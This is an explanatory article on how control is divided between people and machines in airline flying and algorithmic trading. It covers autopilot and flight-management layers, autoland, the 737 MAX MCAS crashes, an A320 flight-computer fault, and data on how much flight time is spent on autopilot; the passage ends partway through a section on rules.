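# Autopilots and trading algorithms: how much of airline flying and stock trading machines control, and what people still oversee

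## What it means for a machine to be in control

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to keep the aircraft on a chosen heading, altitude or route. In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Airlines and stock markets have relied on these technologies for decades, and people now commonly say that airliners fly themselves and that algorithms do most stock trading.

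The claims that machines are in control and that people are in control both have some truth, but judging either requires defining "control". An autopilot holds an altitude that it did not choose. A program that buys shares at 10:42 may be carrying out an instruction that a fund manager gave earlier that morning. People who say the machine is in control tend to mean that it moves the controls or sends the orders, while people who deny it mean that someone else gave the instruction and could cancel it, so the two groups can disagree even when they accept the same facts.

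Control can be split into five functions. Setting the goal means deciding what to achieve, such as landing in Denver or owning 200,000 shares of a company by tonight. Choosing the plan means picking a way to get there, such as a route or a pace at which to buy. Carrying out the plan means making the movements or sending the messages it calls for. Monitoring means comparing what is happening with what should be happening. Intervening means changing the instructions, taking over by hand or stopping the process. A person can perform one function while a machine performs another, and the two can also share a function.

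### Supervisory control

Engineers call the most common way of dividing these functions supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, a machine carries out the task, and the person watches and can step in. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, derive the term from the management of staff, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes a control loop, sensing the result of its own actions and correcting them without waiting for the person, as an autopilot does. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only translates commands into detailed actions or condenses data into a display. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind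 is at work, because they see and act only through the computer.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the person's role as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the experience. These steps are close to the five functions above, but planning includes setting subgoals, and carrying out the task is left out because the computer does it. In an airline or a trading firm, people learn mostly between flights or trading days. The supervisor makes small adjustments at short intervals while monitoring, returns from intervening to give new instructions at longer intervals, and uses what was learned to revise plans at the longest intervals. The work is therefore intermittent and requires more thinking than hand-eye coordination.

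Machines can also be the ones to intervene. In a nuclear power station, an example from the workshop report, electronic triggers start the main emergency systems when something goes badly wrong, while the operators handle the follow-up and deal with lesser faults themselves. Stock markets have similar automatic brakes.

Monitoring is harder to define than the other functions, because someone can hold the job and do little of it. Sheridan and Hennessy connect this with trust. An operator who distrusts a system spends time checking its low-level functions, and past some point prefers to do the task by hand. This depends on how trustworthy the system seems, however reliable it really is. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite research from 1982 in which relative novices, offered a computer algorithm for a task, might choose it despite ready evidence that they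 could do the task better and faster themselves. This matters in aviation, where pilots now spend most of their time watching automated systems instead of flying by hand, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General.

### Levels of automation

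The best-known scale for how people and computers divide work comes from research on remotely operated underwater machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels. At the lowest, the person does the whole job unaided. At slightly higher levels, the computer offers options, and then recommends one. The important change comes near the middle, between a computer that acts only if the person approves and one that acts unless the person objects in time. Higher still, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at the highest level it need not report at all. An engaged autopilot and a running trading program are both above the middle of the scale, because they carry on if the supervisor does nothing.

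A pilot with a good autopilot may have more control over the flight as a whole than one who is busy holding the wings level. A single ladder misses this, because on it every gain for the machine is a loss for the person. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he had expected. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single ladder with four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can rank high on one and low on another. They also argued that automation changes the work people do, as well as taking some of it away.

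The separation is useful in trading. A program that scans a thousand shares and flags a cheap one automates the analysis but leaves the choice to a person. In its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020), the European Securities and Markets Authority places such a tool outside algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade. The five functions are still needed because the four ladders don't show who set the goal or who can stop the whole operation.

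*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) begins by criticizing the traditional practice of giving each task either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels of automation had attracted interest as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and perform better when they had to act.

Airline flying also has intermediate levels of automation. The Inspector General's audit lists four levels for the cockpit. At the one labelled "Manual", the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, is still on, and a display still shows the pilot which way to steer. Only the level below it has everything off. "Manual flying" therefore ordinarily means flying with the autopilot off, whether or not other automation is on.

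### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Arguments about machine control often confuse automation, autonomy and machine learning. An automated system follows rules that people have programmed. An autonomous system acts without a person who is able, or expected, to intervene. Machine learning is a way of building systems by fitting their behaviour to data instead of writing out the rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set before take-off, and the remote pilot has to take over when something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone flies safely without a pilot's intervention and uses artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen emergencies. An airliner on autopilot is automatic by that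 test, because the crew are there to handle events that the programming does not cover.

EASA's wording ties autonomy to artificial intelligence, but a system can have one without the other. A simple program with fixed rules is autonomous if it runs where nobody can reach it, while a learned model may only give advice. EASA's own grading of artificial intelligence in aviation allows for different degrees of autonomy. It runs from Level 0, where a system processes information with no link to any decision, through assistance to people and joint work with them, up to Level 3, where a system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Machine learning differs from other software in the evidence inspectors need. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) explained that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training process, so inspectors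 have to examine those as well as the finished system.

Airliner autopilots and most of the programs that place orders in stock markets are automation. Engineers wrote the rules that an autopilot uses to turn an altitude error into a movement of the tail. EU law, as quoted by ESMA, likewise describes trading systems that make decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". A trading firm may well use machine learning to forecast prices and pass the forecast to a program with fixed rules for sending orders, so some systems combine automation with machine learning. In aviation, the September 2026 paper still lists help for aircrew among the uses that developers are exploring. A few months earlier, EASA (2026) had released for comment a draft of non-binding technical guidance that extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

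### One minute of cruise and one trade

When an airliner cruises at 35,000 feet, its goal comes from people. The airline chose the destination, and an air traffic controller, who must keep aircraft apart, chose the altitude. Most of the plan is the route that the crew loaded earlier into the flight management system, the onboard computer that feeds targets to the autopilot. One of the pilots has since set 35,000 feet on a control panel. The machine carries out nearly all of this plan. If a gust lifts the aircraft by thirty feet, the autopilot lowers the nose slightly and the autothrottle adjusts the thrust, without either pilot touching anything. Above 29,000 feet, the rules let aircraft pass 1,000 feet above one another, half the old minimum, and airlines must use the autopilot to keep that separation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General.

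People and machines both monitor the flight. The pilots watch the flight path, the autopilot's settings and each other. An alert sounds if the aircraft strays from its intended altitude, and the air traffic controller has the altitude displayed on a screen. Either pilot can intervene with a quick-disconnect control, which the FAA requires. The controller can intervene only by radioing the crew a new goal.

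Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 200,000 shares of a company today at no more than $50.20 each. A trader gives the job to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into smaller ones and times them, and instructs it to finish by the close. At 10:42 the program sends an order for 300 shares at $50.10, which trades at once. The fund manager set the goal. The trader and the program shared the planning, with the trader picking the algorithm and the deadline and the program calculating that 300 shares at 10:42 would fit. The program carried out the plan by itself.

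Nobody effectively monitored that trade, because it was over in a fraction of a second. Automatic checks screened the order before it left the firm. The trader watches the parent order, tracking how many of the 200,000 shares the program has bought and at what average price. The trader can pause or cancel the rest of the parent order but cannot undo the purchase of the 300 shares.

Whether the program counts as autonomous therefore depends on the period considered. It was autonomous while trading the 300 shares, since no person could have stepped in, but it was supervised over the day. The gap between these two periods is smaller in the cockpit. A pilot doesn't follow every small movement of the tail, but can notice and correct an unintended climb within a minute.

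Suppose the seller in this trade was a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. No one had told its program to sell those shares. Its owners had set a much broader goal, to make money within certain limits on losses and holdings, and the program decided whether to trade at all. People and programs therefore divided control quite differently on the two sides of the same 300-share trade, but both programs would count in the same way as algorithmic trading.

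### What to count

Any statement about how much machines control also needs a denominator. In aviation, three obvious choices are time in the air, flights and landings. The autopilot's share is then the fraction of time in the air that it was engaged, the fraction of flights on which the crew used it, or the fraction of landings that it flew.

The autopilot's share of flying can vary widely depending on how it is measured. Suppose one flight lasts ten hours and another lasts one hour, and a pilot flies each by hand for a total of ten minutes, including the landing. The autopilot flies for 640 of the 660 minutes, or 97 per cent of the time. It is used on 100 per cent of the flights but makes neither landing. If a flight counted only when the autopilot flew it from take-off to touchdown, the share of flights would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

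What is being measured can also be unclear. The FAA estimate that the Inspector General's audit repeats is the share of flight time that involves the use of "automation". Under the audit's four levels, some automation is running even when a pilot is flying by hand, so the FAA may not have meant the estimate as time on autopilot.

The part machines play in stock trading is usually measured as a percentage of orders, trades or value. An order is an instruction to buy or sell, which the sender may cancel before it is carried out. A trade is a completed exchange between a buyer and a seller. Value is the money that changes hands. Suppose that, in one hour, programs send 1,000 orders for a company's shares and cancel 960 of them, and the other 40 pair off into 20 trades of 100 shares each. In the same hour, brokers arrange two trades of 10,000 shares each by telephone, from four orders, at the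 same price. Programs then account for 99.6 per cent of the orders, 91 per cent of the trades and 9 per cent of the value. Statisticians can count a trade between a program and a person as algorithmic or half algorithmic, or leave it out.

The apparent share of algorithmic trading in a market can depend on whether one counts trades or orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) collected figures from European trading venues on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. It found that most trades at the end of 2019 were non-algorithmic, yet firms that engage in algorithmic trading had entered most of the orders. ESMA suggested that this was because market makers in these contracts quote prices constantly, and most of the quotes never lead to a trade.

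## How an airliner's automatic systems fly a flight

An airliner's automation is hard to count partly because it comes in layers. The innermost layer moves the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that tilt and turn the aircraft. The next layer is the autopilot and autothrottle, and the outermost is the flight management system, which sets their targets. Pilots can take over an outer layer's work, for instance by setting a heading themselves, while the layers inside it keep running.

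### Fly-by-wire and envelope protection

In older airliners, cables and levers connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, usually with help from hydraulic power. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors convert the pilot's stick movements into electrical signals. Computers combine these signals with measurements of the aircraft's speed, attitude and acceleration, then send commands to actuators, the devices that move the surfaces. Airbus has built most of its modern models this way for decades, while Boeing has used fly-by-wire mainly on its wide-body aircraft, according to Flightradar24's *Pilot automation*.

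Even when pilots fly an Airbus by hand, they are giving instructions to computers. When a pilot pulls back on the sidestick in normal flight, the stick position sets how sharply the aircraft should pull up, and the computers calculate the elevator angle needed to do this at the current speed. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft holds its path.

The same computers provide envelope protection, which limits the pilot's commands so that the aircraft stays within safe speeds, angles and loads. Boeing leaves the final authority with the pilot, but Airbus pilots can't override these limits, although Flightradar24 says this applies only when the aircraft has no malfunctions. When enough sensors or computers fail, an Airbus falls back on simpler control rules with fewer protections.

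### Autopilot and autothrottle

The autopilot compares measurements of what the aircraft is doing with a target and computes how to correct the difference. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, it sends commands to the flight-control computers. On an aircraft with mechanical controls, such as the Boeing 737, it drives actuators connected to the same linkages the pilots use.

Suppose the autopilot is holding 35,000 feet and the aircraft sinks to 34,940. Air-pressure sensors supply the measured altitude, and the autopilot subtracts it from the target to get an error of 60 feet. It then converts the error into a pitch angle, the angle of the nose above the horizon:

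commanded pitch = pitch for level flight + (0.005° × altitude error in feet)

If the aircraft needs 2.5° of pitch to fly level, the command is 2.5° + 0.3° = 2.8°. A second, faster loop compares this with the measured pitch and moves the elevator, the hinged panel at the back of the tail:

elevator movement = 1.0 × (commanded pitch − measured pitch)

The elevator's rear edge rises by 0.3°, pushing the tail down and the nose up. As the nose nears 2.8°, the pitch error shrinks and the elevator moves back. At 450 knots, the extra 0.3° of pitch makes the aircraft climb at about 240 feet a minute. By the time it has regained 30 feet, the commanded pitch has fallen to 2.65°, so the climb slows and the aircraft eases back to 35,000 feet.

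The multipliers here are invented, and engineers adjust the real ones for speed and aircraft type. A real autopilot also allows for how fast the aircraft is already climbing, so that it doesn't overshoot. It corrects small errors that persist as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. If the elevator would otherwise have to stay deflected, the autopilot trims the aircraft by changing the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that holds the elevator.

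The autothrottle controls speed with a similar loop. It compares the measured speed with the target and adjusts the engine thrust. The two loops affect each other because a climb slows the plane unless the engines deliver more thrust.

### Flight management system and modes

Pilots had to enter each command directly into early autopilots, whereas a flight management system stores the whole route. It uses the flight plan, the aircraft's weight and fuel, the forecast winds, a database of airports and procedures, and position data from satellites and other sensors. It computes the track to follow, the speed for each stage and where to begin the descent, but it does not move the control surfaces itself.

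Pilots choose where the targets come from by selecting modes. A mode is the rule the autopilot is following, such as "hold this heading" or "follow the stored route". Pilots select modes with knobs and buttons on a panel below the windscreen. On an Airbus, pulling the heading knob makes the autopilot use the heading the pilot has dialled, and pushing it returns steering to the flight management system.

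Some modes change without anyone touching the panel. A climbing aircraft that nears its set altitude switches from climbing to levelling off, and then to holding the altitude. Pilots can also arm a mode so that it takes over when a condition is met. A line of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display shows which modes are active and which are armed, and the crew have to read it to know what the aircraft will do next.

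The table sets out the four levels of cockpit automation in the 2016 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General.

| Level in the audit | Autopilot | Autothrottle | How the crew directs the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Through information programmed beforehand |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | By setting heading, speed and altitude on the control panel |
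| Manual | Off | On | By steering as the flight director indicates, mainly in take-off, initial departure and landing |
| All automation off | Off | Off | By steering without the flight director, for example to avoid another aircraft or recover from a stall |

The four levels cover only three combinations of autopilot and autothrottle, because the top two use the same combination and differ in where the targets come from. They leave out flying with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off, which does happen. According to the audit, some smaller regional jets, such as the CRJ-200, often have no autothrottle, so their pilots set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers.

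### From gate to gate

At the gate before a flight from San Francisco to Denver, the pilots type the route into a unit with a keypad and a small screen, or check a copy that the airline has uploaded. In a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, one captain described doing this before another flight. The crew loaded the flight plan, then received and entered the figures for the aircraft's load five or six minutes before pushing back. They also set the take-off speeds at the gate. These speeds depend on weight, so an error typed at this stage can make them wrong for the take-off.

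Pilots taxi by hand. One of them steers with a small hand wheel and the pedals, following a route that a ground controller has given by radio.

For take-off, a pilot moves the thrust levers forward and the autothrottle, where fitted, sets the exact thrust. The pilot keeps the aircraft straight and pulls the nose up at the calculated speed, while the other pilot watches the instruments and calls out the speeds. The flight director then shows the pilot how steeply to climb. In the United States, the crew may not engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower height and the FAA has approved it.

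Once the autopilot is on, the crew mostly changes its targets during the climb, though they still raise the landing gear and flaps with levers. If a controller clears the flight to 15,000 feet, one pilot repeats the instruction over the radio, the crew enters the new altitude in a window on the control panel, and both pilots check it. The flight management system may have a plan to climb straight to 35,000 feet, but the autopilot levels off at 15,000 because of the number in the window. If nobody changed that number, the controller's instruction would have no effect on the aircraft. In some airspace, controllers send instructions as text messages, which the crew must still accept.

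An instruction to turn works the same way. If the controller wants the flight to head 060 degrees to avoid other traffic, a pilot dials in 060 and selects the heading mode. The stored route stays in the flight management system, but the autopilot stops following it. When the controller later clears the flight directly to a point on the route, a pilot selects that point on the keypad unit and returns to the navigation mode. The autopilot stays on while the aircraft goes from full to tactical auto-flight and back.

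In cruise, the crew monitor the flight's progress and fuel, and ask controllers for changes of course or altitude to avoid bad weather. If another aircraft comes too close, a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, which takes priority over the controller's instructions. On most airliners, the pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. The Airbus A350 and A380 can fly it automatically while the crew tell the controller what is happening.

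The flight management system has by now calculated where to begin descending so that the engines can idle for much of the way down. But the aircraft stays at 35,000 feet until a controller clears it to descend and a pilot sets the new altitude. It may then follow a published arrival route, which the crew select from the database and which sets height and speed limits at a series of points. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in an audit that the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-based procedures of this general kind for departures and arrivals.

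On the approach to Denver, the controller's headings bring the aircraft towards the runway's extended centreline. A pilot arms the approach mode, and the autopilot holds the last heading until its receivers pick up the runway's radio beam, then follows the beam. Many autopilots can fly this path, but the pilots still have to extend the flaps and landing gear at the right speeds.

On most flights, a pilot then presses a button to disconnect the autopilot and lands by hand. After touchdown, automatic brakes slow the aircraft at a rate the crew chose earlier. An Airbus system called brake-to-vacate calculates the braking needed to reach a particular runway exit. A pilot steers off the runway and taxis to the gate.

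### How an automatic landing works

An automatic landing, or autoland, continues the feedback loop down to the runway. It uses the instrument landing system (ILS), in which ground transmitters send one radio beam along the runway's centreline and another up the approach slope, usually at about three degrees. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it is from each beam, and the autopilot steers to reduce both distances to zero, much as it corrected the 60-foot altitude shortfall.

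At about 50 feet, the autopilot stops following the sloping beam and changes to a flare mode, which raises the nose to soften the touchdown, and the autothrottle brings the engines to idle. Without the flare, the aircraft would hit the runway while descending at roughly 700 feet a minute. A radio altimeter measures the height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. In a crosswind, the autopilot also uses the rudder to line the aircraft up with the runway just before the wheels touch. Many systems then keep it on the centreline as it slows down.

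Crews use autoland mainly when visibility is poor, which is also when they are least able to rescue a landing that goes wrong. At 50 feet in thick fog, the aircraft is seconds from the ground and the pilots may see little of the runway. A single autopilot would have no backup if it failed. Two autopilots can check each other, but if they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system disconnects and the crew usually climb away to try again.

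With a third autopilot, a landing can continue after one fails, because the system follows the two that agree. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, calls this arrangement triple modular redundancy, in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter selects the output. Some aircraft achieve the same with two autopilots, each containing a pair of computers that check each other. Regulators allow landings in worse visibility if the system can keep working after a failure.

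Automatic landing also depends on beacons at the airport. These are expensive, and nearby obstacles such as mountains can make them unusable. In the European Commission's *Few aeroplanes land automatically but new systems could make this the norm*, the engineer Heikki Deschacht estimated that only 60 per cent of airports served by Airbus aircraft had an ILS, and said some of those were not good enough for autoland. Deschacht was coordinating a project to develop a camera-based alternative, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Even at a well-equipped airport, controllers have to keep other aircraft and vehicles away from the antennas during automatic landings in fog so that they don't distort the beams.

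Wind also limits autoland. The European Commission article gives a maximum crosswind of just under 46 kilometres an hour, or about 25 knots. This is only a rough guide, because each aircraft type has its own approved limits for crosswinds, headwinds and tailwinds. Fog mainly blocks the pilots' view and has little effect on the ILS radio beams, although the article claims that it makes the ILS harder to use. Pilots may land by hand in crosswinds too strong for autoland, so autoland is more useful in fog than in strong wind.

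### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

If the automation isn't doing what it should, the usual remedy is to disconnect it and "revert to basics", as Flightradar24 puts it. But on the Boeing 737 MAX, another automatic function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could act with the autopilot disconnected. MCAS was part of the software in the flight control computers. The pilot Albright (2019) explains that Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines would have made the aircraft unstable in some rare conditions.

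MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If the stabiliser turns far enough in the nose-down direction, it can overpower a pilot who is pulling back on the control column.

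The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. EASA (2020) concluded from its own review and the accident investigations that one falsely high reading during manual flight with the flaps up could make MCAS trim the nose down in steps. The crew might then be unable to properly counter this with opposite trim.

That sequence began on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, traced the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that was the only source of data for MCAS. Another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

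The false reading that led MCAS to push the nose down also set off a stall warning and an alert that the airspeed readings disagreed, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a proposed rule that used data from the Lion Air flight recorder. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumption was wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly.

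The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the electric trim motor, but they first had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser. Neither the flight manual nor their training had covered MCAS, the head of the Indonesian committee said in a statement quoted in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. He also called the function's design and certification inadequate.

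Maintenance failures contributed too. The same aircraft had suffered similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. One of them, reproduced in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, was that the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stall warning on that flight or the crew's use of the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The next crew therefore took over the aircraft without this information.

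The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, with changes to the software, wiring and pilot training. In the original design, MCAS could activate again after a pilot used the electric trim switches, so it could push the nose back down after the crew had trimmed it up. The new software allows one activation for each episode of high angle of attack, and the trim switches no longer reset it, according to the FAA summary quoted by Aviation Today (2020). The software also compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS from acting when they disagree.

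### The Airbus A320 flight-control computer fix

A more recent failure, on an Airbus A320, occurred in the fly-by-wire layer beneath the autopilot. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air, with the autopilot on, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB account republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

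The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from either the sidestick or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, gives preliminary data showing that the plane pitched nose-down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. This probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. The autopilot helped the plane recover from a fault in the computers that carry out its commands, and a pilot steering with the sidestick would have depended on the same computers.

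Airbus traced the weakness to one combination of hardware and software, known as ELAC B L104. On 28 November, it told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) that this combination was vulnerable to solar flares. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

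The cause of the JetBlue event is less certain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. In May 2026, while the NTSB investigation was still open, Daniels, a safety-software engineer, wrote that he was surprised the update had led to an upset so soon after its release, because engineers have long known of the hazard and EASA and the FAA have published guidance on it. He guessed that L104 had added a function that the other channels did not cross-check.

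EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders on the day of the Airbus alert, before anyone had settled the cause. EASA required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before each aircraft's next flight. It allowed only one exception, which was up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The fix was to return to the previous software, L103+, by either loading it or swapping the computers.

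About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December, according to Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register and estimates that about 550 of them might need the work, which takes three hours of labour per aircraft. EASA's directive of July 2026 keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and allows airlines to install other Airbus-approved ELACs as well as L103+.

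## How much flight time is spent on autopilot

On most airline flights, the autopilot is on for about 90 per cent or more of the time in the air. The most direct evidence comes from flight recorders, which record throughout a flight whether the autopilot is engaged. Airlines routinely download these data to look for safety problems, and universities use some of them for research.

### Flight-recorder evidence

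Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, examined a year of recorder data from a fleet of Airbus A319s. The aircraft made about 14,000 flights, mostly on short routes, with an average of just under 72 minutes in the air. For each flight, Barry added up all the time the autopilot was off, both after take-off and before landing. Nearly 80 per cent of the flights had about four minutes of manual flying or less, and 95 per cent had less than seven minutes and 20 seconds.

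Four minutes of manual flying is 5.6 per cent of a 72-minute flight, which leaves about 94 per cent on autopilot. With 440 seconds of manual flying, the autopilot's share is still about 90 per cent.

A few flights had much more manual flying. Some were training flights, and on others the crew had switched the autopilot off because of a technical problem or perhaps to practise. Barry doesn't give the average manual time, so the fleet's overall share has to be estimated. If 80 per cent of the flights had four minutes of manual flying, the next 15 per cent had 7 minutes 20 seconds, and the last 5 per cent were flown by hand for all 72 minutes, the average would be about eight minutes, and the autopilot would have flown 89 per cent of the time. If the last 5 per cent averaged 20 minutes, which is more likely, the figure would be about 93 per cent. These results come from one fleet of one aircraft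 type, and the share could be different at an airline that encouraged manual flying more or less.

On an 11-hour flight, the same four minutes of manual flying would leave about 99 per cent of the time on autopilot. This calculation assumes that long-haul crews fly by hand for about as long as the A319 crews did, but even half an hour of manual flying would leave more than 95 per cent on autopilot.

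Because flights differ in length, an airline's overall autopilot share depends on whether it is averaged over flights or over hours. Suppose an airline makes nine flights of 72 minutes and one of 11 hours, with four minutes of manual flying on each. Averaging the ten flights' percentages gives 94.9 per cent, which describes a typical flight. The share for a typical hour in the air is the total time on autopilot divided by the total flight time, or 96.9 per cent. This figure is higher because the one long flight accounts for about half of the hours.

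Neither average shows how much manual flying each pilot does. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a simulator study of 126 short-haul and long-haul airline pilots, notes that long-haul crews make only a few flights a month. If each flight includes four minutes of manual flying, split equally between two pilots, a long-haul pilot who makes four flights a month gets eight minutes of practice, while a short-haul pilot who makes 40 gets 80 minutes.

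### The FAA's estimate of 90 per cent

Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90 per cent of the time, according to an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The officials said no industry-wide analysis existed to validate the estimate. The auditors also found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots fly by hand. Only two of the nine airlines they visited had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

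The officials' estimate of 90 per cent is close to the A319 figures, since it would leave about seven minutes of manual flying in a 72-minute flight. It is implausible for an 11-hour flight, where it would leave 66 minutes, because airlines must use the autopilot above 29,000 feet. If the officials were counting all automation and not just the autopilot, 90 per cent is too low even for many short flights. The estimate is best treated as a round number from experienced officials.

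### What pilots report

Pilots' accounts help explain when they fly manually. The largest survey is the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. It had 5,650 respondents, who flew short, medium and long routes. Among the pilots who gave their region, 30 per cent were based in Europe and 26 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa, but only 4 per cent in North America. IATA acknowledged that the geographical spread was not quite adequate.

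Most respondents said that they disconnected the autopilot at a particular altitude on the approach, generally about 1,000 feet. The height for engaging it after take-off varied more. The minimum was usually around 400 or 500 feet, but many flew by hand until the aircraft first levelled off or passed 10,000 feet.

These heights imply rough times for hand flying. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute covers the last 1,000 feet in just under a minute and a half. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute and the pilot engages the autopilot at 1,000 feet, the climb adds half a minute, making the total about two minutes. If the pilot flies by hand up to 10,000 feet, the climb adds five minutes instead, making the total about six and a half. Both totals fit the A319 data, in which most flights had four minutes or less of hand flying and most of the rest had between four and seven.

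Some pilots reported habits well outside this range. One told IATA that they flew every leg by hand up to 15,000 feet and again from 5,000 feet to touchdown. Another said that the autopilot was always on from 200 feet in the climb to 500 feet in the descent. At the same rates of climb and descent, the first pilot would fly by hand for about 15 minutes per flight and the second for less than one minute. On a 72-minute flight, the autopilot would be on for about 80 per cent of the time with the first pilot and 99 per cent with the second.

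Survey answers about manual flying can be hard to interpret. When IATA asked pilots what percentage of their approaches they flew with the autopilot off, 614 of 3,276 said none and 526 said all. IATA did not specify how early in the approach the autopilot had to be off, so pilots with similar habits could have given opposite answers. Fewer pilots flew approaches with the autothrottle and flight director off as well. Of the 3,113 who answered that question, 53 per cent said they never did.

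In a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, 80 per cent of 30 experienced US airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Taken literally, this would be more manual flying than on most of the A319 flights. The pilots may have flown differently from the A319 crews, or meant only part of the time below 10,000 feet. Recorder data are better evidence because they don't depend on pilots' memories or on how they understood a question.

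### The share of landings

Pilots make almost all landings by hand. The European Commission article reports estimates that about 1 per cent of commercial flights use autoland, but it does not name a source for them.

This is consistent with the autopilot's high share of flight time because landing is brief. If a crew that usually disconnects the autopilot at 1,000 feet left it on until touchdown, the autopilot's share of a 72-minute flight would rise by only two percentage points.

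First-hand evidence for the 1 per cent figure is weak. *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation* (Norden, 2011), an article in Airbus's safety magazine by a captain who worked on training policy at the company, reports that one European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years. But it does not give the airline's total number of landings. The 725 would be 1 per cent if the airline made about 24,000 landings a year, or 66 a day, and a smaller share if it made more.

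In the online forum thread *'Autoland' function question for pilots*, Simon asked how often pilots use automatic landing, and a pilot replied that it was probably less than 1 per cent of the time, depending on where one flies. When russ_watters asked a physics forum for statistics in *How often do airliners use autoland?*, a self-described former FedEx autoland engineer answered that airlines must record how many automatic landings their crews attempt and how many succeed, and usually report the numbers to their FAA inspector every month. The engineer did not know of any overall total.

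The same engineer said that FedEx required each aircraft to make a practice autoland every 30 days to remain available for flights into thick fog. To meet such a rule, an aircraft making five flights a day would need one automatic landing in 150 (0.7 per cent), and one making two flights a day would need one in 60 (1.7 per cent). Landings in real fog would add to this share, but some airlines and aircraft do not use autoland at all. A worldwide share of around 1 per cent is therefore plausible, though none of these sources gives the numbers of automatic landings and total landings needed to calculate it.

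The share probably varies a good deal between airlines. Norden recommends considering autoland even without fog, for example after a tiring night flight, when the sun is low and in line with the runway, when the aircraft is overweight, or when one pilot is incapacitated.

### Rules that raise or lower autopilot use

The minimum height for engaging the autopilot after take-off has little effect on total time on autopilot. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute passes the usual US minimum of 500 feet in 15 seconds. Since February 2014, a standard FAA authorisation has let airlines engage the autopilot lower, according to the Inspector General's audit.

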